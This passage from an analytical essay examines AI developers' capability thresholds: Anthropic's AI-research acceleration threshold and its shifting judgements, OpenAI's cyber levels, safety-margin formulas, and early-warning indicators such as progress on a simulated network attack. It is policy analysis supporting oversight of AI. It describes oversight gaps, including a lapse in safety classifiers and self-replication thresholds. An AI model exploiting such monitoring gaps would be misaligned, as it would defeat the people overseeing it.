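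With only ten attempts per version, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65% for three successes and from about 26% to 88% for six. Mythos Preview had clearly become able to finish the attack, but the apparent doubling between its two versions could be due to chance.

### OpenAI's cyber level

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. In August it said it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, and on 1 September it placed Astra at that level. A chart of these levels would be flat for seven months and then jump, even if the models had improved steadily.

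At 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, seven months of progress is about nine points. This is only a rough estimate of the distance between the two levels. OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution, so models may not have actually reached High until after February. The levels also concern hacking ability, which can improve faster or slower than general ability.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster progress

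The second part of Anthropic's AI research threshold is unusual because it concerns the pace of progress instead of what one model can do. Anthropic would consider it met if all of the following were true:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions, and double the fastest extended rate it has seen without them. "Extended" means over at least three generations of models.
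- It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- If the trend continued, it would probably lead to even faster acceleration.

In the policy's example, the rate of progress doubles when effective compute grows 81-fold in a year instead of 9-fold, because 81-fold is two years of growth at the old rate. Anthropic therefore measures progress on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, if growth went from 9-fold to 18-fold a year, progress would be only about 1.3 times as fast.

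In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that the threshold isn't met if AI only makes up for a slowdown. Suppose progress without AI would have fallen from 15 index points a year to seven, but AI research tools keep it at 15. AI has then roughly doubled the pace, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic would not count this, because there would be good reason to expect steady progress to continue. The policy is meant to detect the start of AI improving itself faster and faster, which Anthropic concedes has been hard to define.

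The next table tracks judgements about this threshold through autumn 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared the successive versions of Anthropic's prospectus.

| Date | Judgement |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's risk report puts the acceleration at less than a factor of 2 |
| September | Anthropic judges the threshold unmet in a system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model |
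| 2 November | Anthropic says in its first amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | Ajeya Cotra of METR says it looks as if the threshold "has already been crossed" |
| 9 November | Anthropic says in the Mythos 5.2 system card that this model hasn't met it, but that the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic says in its second amended prospectus that it has met the threshold |

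These judgements conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic based its 10 November decision on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models, so it could consistently say that Mythos 5.2 hadn't met the threshold. Cotra, whom thezvi quotes, relied on her own reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy. Anthropic reached the same conclusion five days later on different grounds.

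METR's formal conclusion was about the models Anthropic had on an earlier date, 15 July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that these models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models hadn't crossed it.

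The disagreement is understandable because the estimate is so close to the threshold. If we treat the interval around METR's estimate of 1.9 as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is very roughly a 40% chance that the true figure was above 2. A yes-or-no answer hides this uncertainty. Outsiders can't check the later decision either, because Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them.

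It is also unclear what the decision requires Anthropic to do. The policy calls a model "highly capable" if it crosses the AI research threshold, and some commitments depend on that label. For example, if Anthropic has such a model or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it promises to delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. But the part of the threshold that Anthropic says it has met describes the company's pace rather than a model. Zinner reports that Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications". The analysis that McCandlish promised in his statement, which ETV Bharat reproduces, is also meant to cover where the company stands in relation to its policy.

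### How far below the danger to put the trigger

A trigger placed exactly at a dangerous ability goes off too late, because models keep improving between tests and the tests contain errors. The safety margin below the dangerous level should be at least

margin = growth rate × (time between tests + time to add safeguards) + measurement error

Suppose an index rises 15 points a year, a developer tests every three months, and a measurement can be wrong by up to 3 points. Models gain 3.75 points between tests, so the trigger has to be about seven points (3.75 plus 3) below the dangerous level, even if the safeguards are ready to switch on. The last column below adds two months to prepare the safeguards.

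| Growth per year | Time between tests | Margin with safeguards ready | Margin with two months' preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 3 months | 6.75 points | 9.25 points |
| 15 points | 6 months | 10.5 points | 13 points |
| 30 points | 3 months | 10.5 points | 15.5 points |
| 30 points | 1 month | 5.5 points | 10.5 points |

If progress doubles in speed, a developer can keep the margin small by testing more often, but only if it can also prepare safeguards faster. With a wide margin, such as the seven-point one, a test score that is 3 points too high could set off the trigger when the model is almost ten points below the dangerous level. The developer would then restrict the model about eight months early, which gives it a commercial reason to prefer a narrow margin.

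The formula assumes steady growth. If the next model gains ten points at once, it can pass both the trigger and the dangerous level between two tests. Developers can reduce this risk by testing models during training instead of waiting until they are finished.

Anthropic's first policy set a sixfold buffer in effective compute. The company dropped it in 2024 because it thought the science of testing was too immature to say how large the buffer should be. The next version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, required a model without stronger safeguards to be "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. A fixed buffer would also have given less time when growth was faster. At the policy's example rate of 9-fold growth a year, a sixfold buffer lasts almost ten months, but if growth were twice as fast, at 81-fold a year, it would last less than five.

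A threshold for the pace of progress is even harder to apply in time. If each test score can again be off by up to 3 points, a gain calculated from two tests could be off by 6. If the normal rate is 15 points a year, a developer would need almost ten months of data to be certain that the rate had doubled to 30, because only then would the gains expected at the two rates differ by more than 12 points. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that it has failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. This is a good reason for its policy to count expected acceleration as well as observed acceleration, even though forecasts are harder for outsiders to check.

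The public gets its information even later. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and each report can be up to 30 days out of date when it appears. Just before a new report, the last one could be about seven months out of date. At 15 points a year, capabilities would rise almost nine points in that time. Anthropic promises extra analyses for models that pose significantly greater risks, but it decides which models those are.

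### Vague, movable and easy to stay below

Critics can reasonably call the definitions vague, since two experts could agree on everything a model does and still disagree about whether it "significantly" helps an undergraduate make a weapon. But a precise threshold can be worse if it measures the wrong thing. Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. A year later, the company decided that this ability, at the level it had originally considered, didn't call for those safeguards, and it made the threshold a trigger for further testing instead.

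That change also illustrates the complaint that developers move their thresholds. Anthropic added its AI research threshold in October 2024, split it into two levels in March 2025, and revised it again in April and July 2026. It also revised its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026. The July change took effect on July 8, a week before the date that the August risk report covers. Anthropic gave a sensible reason for it, but when a model is this close to the threshold, outsiders can't easily tell a clarification from a convenient adjustment.

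thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects companies to ignore or rewrite a threshold if a model crosses it but seems harmless. He also expects them to act as if a model had crossed one if it is obviously dangerous in the way the rule was meant to catch. He would still prefer companies to honour a threshold when they think a crossing shouldn't count.

Thresholds can also miss harm that builds up gradually. If AI made fraud 10% more profitable every quarter, fraud would be almost seven times as profitable after five years, even though no single model had made much difference. Anthropic's policy covers only catastrophic risks and leaves other harms to the company's usage rules. Even a catastrophe could develop this way, if people lost their influence over AI little by little. More thresholds at lower levels would help, as would regular reporting of the underlying scores. Anthropic's policy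 suggests adding some lower thresholds that are easier to measure and trigger weaker safeguards.

The usual objection to a continuous scale is that its scores don't oblige anyone to act. An index can rise by 15 points every year without ever reaching a point at which a company has to stop. Anthropic's earlier policy did have such a point. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes it as a binary trigger that would have stopped training at a given threshold unless the company could be certain of safety. Version 3.0 of the policy replaced the trigger with more flexible responses in February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this version the most significant update to the policy so far.

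*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* criticises Anthropic for abandoning commitments that people had relied on, including one not to proceed if that would be dangerous. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the update, replies that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors didn't make similar commitments. Both points seem right, and together they weaken the case for voluntary thresholds. A threshold obliges a company to act only if the company can't easily change the rule or the consequences on its own. The current policy separates Anthropic's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it can't commit to following alone.

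Crossing a threshold also doesn't guarantee that the safeguards will work. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, says that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers meant to block dangerous requests. The company rated the risk from non-novel weapons as higher than it had previously thought. No measure of the models' ability would have shown this increase.

### What predicts a crossing

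Too few thresholds have been crossed to test any predictor properly, and in the case of AI research, the developer itself decided whether the threshold had been crossed. The evidence still counts against some of the quantities on the causal chain.

Training compute was a poor predictor of Anthropic's acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in compute hadn't caused it. Tests of research skill also failed when they were most needed. According to the commentary on the August report, Anthropic's best tests had saturated, which made the company less sure of its "low" rating for the risk from automated research. The capability index showed the acceleration, but only after the research behind the new models had been done.

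Earlier signs might come from inside the research process, such as the share of work that AI leads or how quickly algorithms improve. In its review of Anthropic's February report, METR recommended publishing more leading indicators of this kind. In August, Anthropic's indicators correctly pointed to acceleration, but METR thought the public report understated it.

For hacking, we can compare the time horizon with AISI's results. METR estimates that Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, which on METR's curve implies about a 39% chance of success on a typical 20-hour task. The lower bound for Mythos Preview is 16 hours, which implies about 45%. On AISI's 20-hour attack, Opus 4.6 never succeeded and Mythos Preview succeeded 30% of the time. The horizon was a fair guide to Mythos Preview but would have predicted the first complete attack too early. AISI's attack used only one simulated network,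 so we can't tell whether the same would happen elsewhere.

Progress through the attack itself gave the more useful warning, because Opus 4.6 was getting halfway through before any model could finish. A developer that wants early warning of a harm that requires a complete chain of steps should probably track each step separately, and use the time horizon or a capability index to estimate how soon models will be able to complete the remaining steps.
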